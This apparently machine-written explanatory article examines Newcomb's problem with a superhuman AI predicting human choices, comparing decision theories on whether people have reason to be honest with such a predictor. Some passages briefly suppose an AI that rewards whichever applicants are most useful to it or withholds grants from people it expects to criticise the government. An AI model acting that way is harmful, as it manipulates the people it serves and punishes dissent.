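# Newcomb's problem with superhuman AI as the predictor and humans as the predicted party

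## Newcomb's problem with a person as the predicted party

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory about a choice that another party has already predicted. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A predictor with a strong record sets two boxes in front of someone. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the choice, the predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the person to one-box and left the box empty if it expected them to two-box. The contents can no longer change.

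Recent research on AI often makes the AI the chooser in Newcomb's problem. In the reverse case, a human chooses and an AI system is the predictor, which forecasts the human's choice and acts on the forecast. Suppose an AI could predict what individual people will do better than any human observer can, and gave out money, work or trust based on its predictions. People might then have a reason to be reliably honest toward it, even where nobody could catch them lying. Whether they would have such a reason is contested, and much of the dispute already arises in the original two-box problem.

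### The two arguments

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. Taking both pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. In game theory terms, two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

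The argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually end up with more money. The predictor is usually right, so nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box gets $1 million, and nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000. The expected payoff (each possible payoff weighted by its probability given the person's choice) is therefore far higher for taking one box.

People still disagree about whether to take one box or both. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) gives Nozick's tally of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* to resolve the puzzle: 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*. Many of the letter writers thought two-boxers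 were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick pointed out that someone who accepts the dominance argument fully expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks it right to take both boxes.

The predictor need not be anywhere near perfect for the two arguments to collide. Write p for its accuracy, the probability that the prediction matches the choice, and assume for now that p is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. The statistician Radford Neal, in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), sets out the standard calculation:

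- One box: p × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000.

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff, conditional on the choice, when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or p is greater than 0.5005. This value is the threshold accuracy, above which the choice that the predictor rewards has the higher conditional expected payoff. It is only slightly above the accuracy of a coin toss because the prize is a thousand times the sure gain. For a prize M and a sure gain K, the threshold is 1/2 + K/(2M), so it rises as the sure gain grows relative to the prize.

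Nozick thought that nobody would give up the sure $1,000 if the predictor were only 60% accurate. Neal doubts this. At that accuracy, the expected value is $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both, so one-boxers have no reason to require a more accurate predictor.

The dominance argument does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. Let q be the probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. q is the same for either choice because the choice cannot change what the predictor has already done. Raising the predictor's accuracy p from 0.6 to 0.99 does not affect the $1,000 difference, so better prediction alone will not settle the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers.

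### Three decision theories

Each argument has a general theory behind it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a person should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Learning that one has taken only the opaque box is good news because it means the million is probably there, so EDT recommends one box whenever p exceeds the threshold. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a person should choose the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed what is already settled, so CDT recommends both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that both theories look for the act with the best spread of outcomes, but only CDT holds constant the things outside the chooser's control.

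Nozick used a story to show why someone might insist on the causal version. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One died young of an inherited disease, which he passed on along with a tendency toward scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career but considers professional baseball, because choosing baseball would be evidence that he has the other father and will live. His choice of career is evidence of who his father is but does not affect it, and Nozick called the son's reasoning "perfectly wild".

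Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer proposal, gives the same answer as Nozick about the son but still recommends taking one box. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say the chooser should treat a decision as the output of a procedure, and choose as if setting that output wherever anyone runs or models the procedure. A good predictor builds some model of how the person decides, so the prediction and the choice both depend on the same decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. They illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, each computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows it too, because both are computing the same sum. If the calculators also happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, and painting one green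 would reveal nothing about the other. A disease gene is like the paint because it doesn't compute the son's decision.

If the predictor is 99% accurate, a person following FDT expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. EDT gives the same figures by different reasoning. FDT is the least established of the three theories. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that perhaps its largest open problem is how to tell which things depend subjunctively on which others. Critics such as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz hold that taking both boxes is the rational choice, however well one-boxers do.

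### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) bears much more directly on honesty than Newcomb's boxes of money do. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver for miles stops, and he promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. Once he is home, he will have nothing to gain by paying. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, he knows this about himself, and a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. So the driver disbelieves him and leaves him there for the night. He would have done better if he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep promises even when that is worse for him. He cannot solve the problem by deciding on the spot to pay because, as Parfit points out, nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

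In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller is dying, rescue is worth the equivalent of $1,000,000, the fare is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. On their analysis, someone following CDT would not pay after arriving in the city. Neither would someone following EDT, because by then the rescue is certain and paying is evidence only of being $1,000 poorer. The driver foresees this and leaves both behind. Someone following FDT would pay, so the driver gives them the ride.

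The hitchhiker case differs from Newcomb's problem in that the traveller in the city already knows that the driver trusted him, while the person facing the boxes doesn't know what the predictor did. EDT recommends one-boxing only because of this uncertainty.

### The aid report example

In a hypothetical version of Newcomb's problem, an AI system runs an aid programme and has already decided whether to grant an applicant $10,000. It used what it knows of her to predict whether her final report will be true, and it approved the grant if and only if it predicted a true report. She still has to file the report, and she will learn the decision only afterwards. A false report would gain her $1,000, and nobody will ever check it.

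| | AI predicted a true report | AI predicted a false report |
|---|---|---|
| She files a true report | $10,000 | $0 |
| She files a false report | $11,000 | $1,000 |

A true report has an expected payoff of p × $10,000. A false one has p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $11,000, or $11,000 − p × $10,000. The true report has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds 0.55, the same threshold that Neal gives for any version of Newcomb's problem in which the prize is ten times the sure gain. At an accuracy of 0.9, the true report's expected payoff is $9,000 and the false report's is $2,000. At 0.6 the figures are $6,000 and $5,000, and at 0.5 the false report's is higher by $1,000. Once the AI has made its decision, though, a false report pays $1,000 more whatever that decision was. EDT therefore recommends the truth above the threshold, and CDT recommends the lie at any accuracy. FDT recommends the truth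 if the AI made its forecast by modelling how she decides.

The calculations include only money. Most people have other reasons to tell the truth, but the example leaves those reasons out so that we can see whether the prediction adds another reason.

The assumption that p is the same for both kinds of applicant also matters, because without it an AI with high overall accuracy can leave applicants no incentive to be honest. Suppose 95 applicants in 100 report truthfully and the AI predicts a true report from everyone. It is right 95% of the time, but it pays liars and truth-tellers alike, so lying is worth an extra $1,000. If the AI's accuracy can differ between the two groups, honesty has the higher expected payoff only when the two accuracies add up to more than 1.1. Here they add up to exactly 1, since the AI is right about every honest applicant and wrong about every liar.

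### What changes when the predictor is an AI

People already predict one another's honesty. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, the blogger jacktlab quotes the AI researcher Nicky Case on how people try to guess who would cheat even if nobody could detect or punish it. Two people can predict each other about equally well. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, the traveller can study the driver's face while the driver studies the traveller's.

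The applicant and the AI do not stand in that relation. The AI may have her correspondence, her past reports and the behaviour of many people like her, while she has the AI's stated rule and perhaps its published record. Nozick imagined his predictor as a graduate student from another planet testing a theory of human psychology, which fits an advanced AI better than it fits a human driver. The AI would need to predict only one simple decision, a much smaller task than reproducing the whole person or forecasting her life. Nate Soares's *Notes on "Can you control the past"* describes a predictor that cannot foresee what someone will draw but can easily foresee whether that person will take one box.

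The applicant cannot model the AI well enough to confirm that it follows its own rule or is as accurate as its operators claim, so she has to take p largely on trust. People seem willing to do so on little evidence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments in which over 40% of those who played for real money against an AI predictor gave up a guaranteed dollar without knowing anything about the predictor's reliability.

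Much AI research studies the opposite case, where the model chooses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), for instance, tested which decision theory AI models think is correct, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. Those results concern what models endorse when asked, so they don't settle how a model would treat a person whose choices it could foresee.

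### Prediction, reward and dependence

Even if the AI can predict people, whether they are better off being honest with it depends on three separate questions.

Whether the AI can predict what this person will do is an empirical question. In the aid report example, the required accuracy is 0.55 for both honest and dishonest applicants.

The example stipulates that the AI rewards honesty. Skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee this, since an AI that predicted every report perfectly could still fund everyone, no one, or whichever applicants were most useful to it. Soares warns in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) against assuming that an advanced AI would leave humanity a share of the universe for game-theoretic reasons, even if the AI itself reasoned along the lines of FDT.

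Suppose the AI forecasts honesty using only applicants' postal districts, and is right 90% of the time about both honest and dishonest applicants. An applicant who knows this and knows her district can work out what the AI predicted. Her report gives her no further evidence about the grant, and the forecast did not depend on how she decides, so all three theories recommend lying despite the AI's high accuracy. Philosophers say that the district "screens off" her choice from the prediction. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that most supposed everyday examples of Newcomb's problem stop being examples once we account for such information.

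Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, go further and trace the whole paradox to this question of dependence. On their account, one-boxers assume that the predictor controls how often its forecast matches each choice, two-boxers assume that the chooser can act independently of the forecast, and no single game allows both. They conclude that the usual statement of the problem does not specify which game is being played. Neal replies that their version of the two-boxers' game leaves out the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the puzzle. The reply seems right, because a causal decision theorist can accept that forecasts and choices match and deny only that the choice causes the match.

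Different answers to these questions lead to four views of how people should deal with an AI that predicts them well. The first is that accurate prediction gives people a reason to be honest, because a person's way of deciding shapes both the AI's forecast and what the person reports. The second is that it is rational to cultivate the rewarded disposition beforehand, but not to act on it at a loss when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out this view for the boxes in Newcomb's original problem. The third is that a superhuman AI would have no reason to reward human honesty, however well it could foresee it. The fourth is that people should stay hard to predict, because whoever can foresee their choices can exploit them.

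## The view that accurate prediction gives people a reason to be honest

The applicant in the aid report example cares only about money and knows that nobody will check her report. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should still tell the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about Newcomb's problem applies to her case step by step, though they did not write about aid reports. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time for both honest and dishonest applicants.

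### How an applicant following FDT reasons

She begins with what the AI modelled, which is the way she turns what she knows about the grant, the $1,000 and the lack of checks into a true or false report. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this way of deciding as a function, a fixed mapping from beliefs and goals to acts. The AI bases its forecast on some representation of the function, perhaps a simulation or only a set of notes.

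Next she works out which facts depend on the function's output. These are her report, the AI's forecast and, through the forecast, whether she gets the grant. She holds fixed the size of the grant, the $1,000 and the lack of checks, because they do not depend on the output.

She then compares the function's possible outputs. If it outputs a true report, the AI probably predicted one, and she can expect $9,000 at this accuracy. If it outputs a false report, the AI probably predicted that, and she can expect only $2,000. So she files a true report. An applicant following causal decision theory (CDT) varies only the physical act of filing and holds the chance of approval fixed, so she lies.

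One objection is that once the applicant has settled on telling the truth, she can be 90% sure of the grant, so she might as well lie and take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if she imagines herself lying, she must also imagine the function giving a different output, which an AI that had modelled the function would probably have foreseen too. In their view, imagining a different report but the same forecast is like imagining that a working calculator gets a sum wrong. Their argument doesn't require her to believe that her report affects the past.

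At other accuracies, telling the truth is better if choosing it raises the chance of approval by more than ten percentage points, because a lie gains a tenth of the grant's value. If the AI is equally accurate for both kinds of applicant, this happens above the 0.55 threshold. But under FDT, the increase counts only to the extent that it comes from the AI modelling her decision. If most of the AI's accuracy comes from facts such as her age and district, her way of deciding might change the chance of approval by only five points, and lying would then be the better choice under FDT.

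Nobody has a good method for working out how much the applicant's decision shifts the forecast. If the function yields a true report in her situation, it does so as a matter of logic, so it is logically impossible for it to yield a false one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities. They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to think about what follows. That is a fair defence of the general idea, but it doesn't tell the applicant whether her decision shifts the forecast by five points or by eighty.

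### Why act as if bound

Yudkowsky and Soares direct their argument from precommitment at people who accept CDT. Suppose that, before the AI makes its forecast, someone offers the applicant a contract that forces her to report truthfully, and the AI can see whether she signs. She should sign even on causal grounds, because signing improves her chance of a grant. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to sign, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had signed. This saves the cost of the contract and also works for people who had no warning that a forecast was coming.

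The contract also helps distinguish real prediction from mere correlation. If the AI forecasts honesty from postal districts alone, signing does not change the forecast, and the applicant should decline. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with an example in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Someone following CDT would refuse a binding promise not to smoke, because keeping it would not prevent the cancer.

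Defenders of two-boxing usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that someone could devise a game to reward any foolish theory, even one that says to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what people do in it, whatever reasoning leads them there. The aid programme is fair in this sense. An applicant who tells the truth out of habit or religious conviction gets the same grant as one who has worked through the mathematics, provided the AI can foresee their honesty. A causal decision theorist can still say that lying was the better act for anyone already facing the form, but can't claim that people who follow CDT do worse because the programme penalises their theory itself.

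FDT still recommends honesty if the AI announces its approval before she files, provided the AI based that approval on a forecast of what she would do after hearing it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) now recommends lying, just as it tells Parfit's hitchhiker not to pay once he is safely in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the equivalent case with two transparent boxes. By their method, an applicant who would tell the truth after an approval expects about $9,100, and one who would lie expects $2,000. FDT recommends honesty only where a forecast of honesty brings a reward, and the AI never forecast what she would do after a refusal, so FDT advises her to lie then and collect $1,000. The AI wrongly refuses the honest applicant one time in ten, so this adds $100 to her expected total.

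### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, gives a much older argument that needs no theory of functions or logical dependence. He compares two kinds of people. Straightforward maximisers always do whatever benefits them most. Constrained maximisers keep fair and mutually beneficial agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when cheating would benefit them more. Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers can do better, even though straightforward maximisers have the extra option of cheating, because people can partly see whom they are dealing with and leave likely cheats out of their agreements.

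Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls objecting that it would be best to look trustworthy and cheat in secret. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" to manage it. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's theory, explains that translucent people can neither completely hide nor completely display their dispositions. Gauthier therefore argues that constrained maximisers do better provided that there are enough of them and they can usually recognise one another without mistaking cheats for constrained maximisers.

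Some illustrative numbers show how the parts of this condition trade off. Strangers meet in pairs and may make an agreement. If both keep it, each gets $2,000. If one cheats, the cheat gets $3,000 and the other gets nothing. If they make no agreement, each gets $1,000. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, a the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and b the chance that one of them trusts a cheat by mistake. The expected payoffs are:

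- Constrained maximiser: $1,000 + r × a × $1,000 − (1 − r) × b × $1,000.
- Straightforward maximiser: $1,000 + r × b × $2,000.

Constrained maximisers do better than cheats when a/b is greater than 1 + 1/r, where a is how often constrained maximisers recognise each other, b is how often cheats fool them, and r is the share of the population who are constrained maximisers. If they make up half the population, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If they make up only a tenth, they must do so more than eleven times as often. When they make up half the population and recognise each other 90% of the time, they average $1,350 and cheats average $1,200 if cheats fool them 20% of the time. If cheats fool them 40% of the time, constrained maximisers average $1,250 and cheats average $1,400.

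An AI that read people far better than they read one another would push b towards zero, which helps trustworthy people. But Gauthier assumes that people can read each other, and here only the AI can read the other party. A constrained maximiser cooperates only with those she expects to reciprocate, so she also needs grounds to believe that the AI will keep its side of the agreement. In the aid report example, she has those grounds because the AI is stipulated to follow a fixed rule.

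That stipulation also protects the example from a criticism of Gauthier's mathematics. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, finds that the argument works only for a single rational person entering a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational parties each choose a disposition, both become constrained maximisers only under very demanding assumptions. An applicant facing an AI with a fixed rule is in the first situation, but she would be in the second if the AI chose its strategy in response to hers.

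Gauthier also claims that keeping the agreement is itself rational because it comes from a disposition that was rational to have. Parfit rejects this inference. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) asks what such a disposition could be. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit, that makes people cooperate whatever they want at the time, but then it is hard to call their cooperation voluntary. Or it might be a new preference for dealing fairly with similar people, but then they are no longer restraining themselves. MacIntosh favours the second reading. On that reading, an applicant who became trustworthy would no longer care only about money, and the $1,000 might not tempt her at all.

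### Christiano's rule

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a rule for everyday decisions. Like other consequentialists, he judges acts by their results, but he pretends that choosing an act would make everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it. Suppose a friend has told him a secret and he is tempted to pass it on. Under the rule, he considers what would have happened if the friend had known he would tell. In many cases the friend would never have confided in him, and losing that confidence is usually worse than anything he could gain by telling. He counts this loss against telling even though the friend has already confided in him.

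A forerunner of this idea is Christiano's *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013), which proposes a theory that recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. People would tell few secrets to followers of a theory that recommended betraying confidences, so Christiano's theory recommends keeping them.

Christiano knows that his present choices do not magically change what people believed earlier. He argues that pretending they do gives roughly the right answer, because people form their expectations of him in several real ways, and nearly all of these give him a reason to act with integrity. He says that some of them count only because he uses updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, but he does not say which. The table separates those from the rest.

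| What others go by | How a choice bears on it | Does this count under CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| Past dealings with the person | The act becomes part of the record for next time | Yes, if the other party learns of it |
| Reputation | Word of the act spreads | Yes, if anyone learns of it |
| Experience of similar people | The act colours how others treat people like them, and similar people tend to choose alike | The effect on treatment counts, the similarity of choices does not |
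| Reading of character | A trait shapes both the impression a person gives and the later act | As a reason to have the trait, but not to act on it afterwards |
| Reasoning about what the person will do | The other party models the same way of deciding that produces the act | No |

In the aid report example, nobody will ever learn whether the report was true, so it can't affect the applicant's record or reputation. The AI has to base its forecast on her earlier conduct, people like her, signs of her character or a model of how she decides. A superhuman predictor would probably rely on such a model far more than a human acquaintance could. So as prediction improves, Christiano's case for honesty depends more on the AI's model of her decisions, the source that a causal decision theorist is least willing to count as giving her a reason to be honest.

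### Small chances of getting caught

Christiano also has an argument that a causal theorist can accept. In his example, Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing that Bob has behaved badly. Christiano expects her to react about ten times more strongly if she catches him in the second case, so Bob has about as much to fear in both cases. Alice needs a larger penalty to deter behaviour that she rarely sees. She also has only a tenth as much evidence about how people act when they are that unlikely to get caught, so she learns more from each instance. And people are especially suspicious of anyone who cheats when it seems safe.

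If Bob has a 50% chance of being caught and would lose $2,000 in goodwill, his expected cost is $1,000. If the chance is 5% and the loss is $20,000, the expected cost is the same. On this reasoning, the case for behaving well hardly weakens as detection becomes less likely, and disappears only when detection is impossible. Christiano considers the case where nobody could ever find out a very special one and a poor guide to ordinary life.

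One commenter on the post objected that people can rarely tell how likely a wrongdoer thought discovery was, so they can't scale their reactions so precisely. The argument is also weaker when discovery is very unlikely. If the aid programme checked one report in a hundred, an applicant would have to expect to lose more than $100,000 if caught for the check to outweigh a $1,000 gain. Few people filling in an aid form have that much goodwill at stake. Where checks are this rare, most of the incentive to be honest would have to come from the AI's forecast.

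The same commenter complained that these are ordinary consequentialist reasons for honesty and don't support the rule itself. The complaint has some merit, since the rule is a shortcut that Christiano defends partly for its convenience. Following it is simpler than calculating when one can safely skimp, and it makes cooperation possible without explicit contracts. He also says he is willing to give up a little for the people around him, a motive that the applicant in the example doesn't have.

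Six years later, Christiano wrote in the comments that he still broadly endorsed the post, though he was less confident about everything in the area. He had come to think that some of his attempts to fit common-sense morality into consequentialism involved motivated reasoning. But he had grown more sympathetic to the idea that people have reason to cooperate with distant strangers who reason as they do, which strengthened the consequentialist case. He thought such arguments were useful for clarifying moral intuitions in strange cases, such as people's obligations towards AI systems. He had also become more hesitant about retaliating against people who wronged him because they expected to get away with it, which the original post allowed.

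### When the audience is hostile

In *Taking integrity literally*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman agrees that the rule is on the right track but thinks it explains only one part of integrity, keeping one's word to other people. He thinks it leaves out integrity of character, which he describes as an ability to hold beliefs and make promises independently of one's surroundings.

Hoffman tests the rule on someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. If everyone knew what kind of person does this, the neighbours would be appalled and the regime would react even more harshly, and the rule appears to count both reactions against hiding them. Christiano replies that the person need only imagine the neighbours knowing that if someone disagreed this deeply with the regime, they would act subversively. Hoffman answers that even this is dangerous to reveal under a regime that punishes people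 merely for thinking independently. He thinks the neighbours' disappointment might matter practically but should have almost no moral weight. He suspects the solution is to separate the parts of a relationship where people are trying to share information from the parts where they are trying to conceal it.

This objection is more serious for an AI predictor than for a neighbour, because the AI could forecast what someone thinks, whereas neighbours usually have to be told. Choosing as though a predictor could see every disposition is safest when the predictor rewards good dispositions. If the AI withheld grants from people it expected to criticise the government, someone who chose this way would feel pressure to stop being a critic.

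### Which kinds of honesty the arguments support

The three arguments give people a reason to be honest only if the predictor rewards honesty. Suppose the AI gave grants to applicants it expected to praise the programme, and this applicant thought the programme was badly run. By the same reasoning, FDT would recommend that she praise it. A reward for one true report also wouldn't give her a reason to be truthful elsewhere, unless the AI also predicted her other statements or judged her overall honesty.

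"Honesty" also covers at least three different things: not asserting what you believe to be false, disclosing what you know whether or not anyone has asked, and keeping promises. People often do one without the others, as when someone tells no lies but volunteers nothing.

The aid report example is about lying, whereas Gauthier's argument and Parfit's hitchhiker are about promises. Gauthier's argument applies only to agreements that benefit both sides. Proposals for developers to be honest with AI systems, such as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, rely mainly on making promises credible and on deals that benefit both sides, rather than on the AI's ability to predict people.

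Christiano's rule covers all three kinds but makes none of them absolute. He tries to do what he says he will do, but treats breaking a promise as a downside to weigh against others. He is even more permissive about disclosure. If someone asks him a question and "I don't think I should answer that" would give the secret away, he says he will probably lie. He considers this consistent with the rule because he is content for people to know that he behaves this way. People who know this will learn little from his denials on sensitive subjects, which is roughly what he wants.

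A commenter suggested avoiding the lie by also refusing to answer some harmless questions, so that a refusal reveals nothing. This works if the listener can't tell which refusals are hiding something. An AI that modelled people well might often be able to tell, and might also detect the lie. None of the three arguments gives the applicant a reason to help the AI. If its rule concerns only whether her report is true, she can report truthfully for the sake of the grant and still decline to discuss her brother's debts.

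## The view that honesty is worth acquiring but not worth its cost when the moment comes

Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would lie on the aid report, but may still have good reason to become honest first. Suppose the applicant hears about the programme a month before the AI makes its forecast. If she becomes honest and the AI can detect this, she causes it to predict a true report. At an accuracy of 0.9, this raises her expected payoff by $7,000. But once the AI has decided, a false report gains her $1,000 whether or not she has the grant. Under CDT, she should therefore become honest before the forecast and lie afterwards if she still can.

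### Binding oneself in advance

On this view, a person would do better if she couldn't lie later. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers it uncontroversial that anyone who knows a Newcomb problem is coming, and can commit to one box before the prediction, should do so. By committing, he means turning one's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without reconsidering it. A rational person might therefore end up taking one box, but could not rationally decide to take it at that point.

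A causal theorist therefore rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's step from signing a binding contract to behaving as though one had signed it. Signing changes what the AI sees before it makes its prediction, whereas behaving as though one had signed, once the prediction is made, only loses one the $1,000. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the further question of whether people can bind themselves by willpower alone.

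People often aren't told in advance that they will be predicted, but Schwarz doubts that they should turn themselves into one-boxers just in case. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", a second demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only for people it thinks would take both boxes in the original problem. Committed two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and committed one-boxers with $1,000. Without knowing more about the world, he says, we can't tell which demon we are more likely to meet. A commenter replied that people give one another trust and power because of their character all the time, whereas vengeful demons are rare. The commenter is probably right about most employers, lenders and aid programmes, although a gang looking for a forger would reward dishonesty.

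### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Suppose 100 honest applicants and 100 dishonest ones apply, and the AI is right about 90 of each. The honest applicants collect $900,000 in total, and the dishonest ones collect $200,000. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with this sort of result, asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1981 that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had already reserved it for irrational people by the time they chose. In the aid programme, the AI had refused 90 of the liars before they filled in the form, and telling the truth would have cost each of them $1,000 without getting them a grant. James Joyce, another defender of CDT, added in 1999 that a two-boxer can consistently wish she had been the kind of person the predictor rewards. That wish is about what she was like before the prediction, so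 it gives her no reason to give up $1,000 now.

Parfit had gone further and argued that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In his example, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) stresses that this is not a contradiction, because a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act. A causal theorist can therefore admit that honest applicants do better and still deny that any of them was right to file a true report.

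Two-boxers have their own taunt, that every one-boxer could have done better by taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend who can see inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, he will hope that the chooser takes both. Likewise, a clerk who had read the AI's decision and wanted the applicant to have as much money as possible would hope that she lied.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory (EDT), devised a sequel to Newcomb's problem to turn this taunt against CDT. After choosing their boxes, people must bet on whether the predictor was right. If the predictor is accurate enough, someone following CDT bets that it was right, whichever boxes they took. But for each resulting combination of boxes and bet, another pays $50 more whatever the predictor did. Neal answers that someone who used CDT to plan both steps would keep changing their mind, because leaning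 toward either choice makes the other look better. Their final choice would be close to random, so no realistic predictor could forecast it.

### Neal's realisable Newcomb problems

Neal thinks the debate has gone on for 57 years because people argue about a predictor without saying how it works. His paper, dated August 2026, describes one that somebody with enough money and few scruples could build today. It sorts people into groups by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, whether they have studied philosophy and how large their brains are. The operators find out how each group chooses by putting a sample of people through a fake version of the problem, perhaps with bribed witnesses to vouch for the predictor's record. They then adjust the accuracy they advertise until it matches what they can achieve.

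In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a group where 55% do. If the operators always predict the majority choice in each group, they correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If they instead predict one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger group, they correctly predict 77% of each. That is well above the threshold of 50.05%, so EDT and CDT already recommend opposite choices.

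People must not know enough to work out what was predicted about them, unlike the applicant who knew her postal district. Neal suggests that the operators keep the groups secret, or define them by things like gene variants that people don't know they have. Someone might also suspect that she is too unusual for the advertised accuracy to apply to her, and sometimes she would be right. Suppose the operators advertise 70% accuracy, and she knows that she belongs to the smaller of two groups, with a fifth of the population, but has no idea how either group chooses. By Neal's calculation, she should think there is about a 63% chance that the operators' prediction about her is correct.

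Neal argues that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. He starts with a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that people in this case should smoke if they enjoy it. Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) can agree, since on their account the craving is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds none. Neal then changes the case so that everyone craves cigarettes equally, and the lesion works by making people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as causal decision theory (CDT), that tells them to smoke. The craving is no longer evidence of the lesion, but choosing to smoke is, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks smoking is still the right choice. He adds that someone following EDT would apparently pay to find out whether they had the lesion and then smoke whatever the answer, when they could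 have smoked without paying.

His next case is an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. Participants learn that either 80% or 20% of the population takes one box, but not which. Every opaque box contains $1 million if most people take one box, and nothing otherwise. Someone who considers herself typical should be 80% confident that most people choose as she does, so EDT recommends one box. But everybody finds the same thing in the opaque box, and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so one-boxers can't ask them "why ain'cha rich?" If an aid programme worked like this, the AI would approve a whole town whenever it expected most residents to be truthful, and every liar would end up with $1,000 more than her honest neighbours.

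Neal then returns to predictions about individuals, imagining a town of Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry, and a predictor that is right 80% of the time for reasons the residents don't know. He argues that if a resident discovered exactly which influences linked her choice to the prediction, she would see that she should take both boxes, whatever the influences were. He concludes that she should take both even without knowing them. Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. He thinks different choices can be rational in the two situations, because her choice is evidence about the box before she learns the influences but not afterwards.

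Neal suspects that uncertainty misleads one-boxers. He cites a 1992 study in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a highly accurate program had predicted their choice. The program did not exist and only about a dollar was at stake, but 65% took one box. The study also found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's choice, although they would defect if they knew it, whichever choice it was.

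The impersonal problem is Neal's most persuasive case, but it loses some of its force when the predictions are individual again, because one-boxers then do leave richer on average. Neal calls the taunt "at least somewhat troubling", even though he rejects it.

### When the person deciding may be a simulation

Neal reaches the opposite conclusion about a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that to be right 99.99% of the time, it would have to measure a person's brain and simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room she is sitting in. Statistics about groups are not enough to predict whether a particular memory will surface while she deliberates, or whether her pencil will break halfway through a calculation.

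He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, the simulated person is conscious and has much the same thoughts as the real one, so someone choosing between the boxes can't tell which of the two she is. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half:

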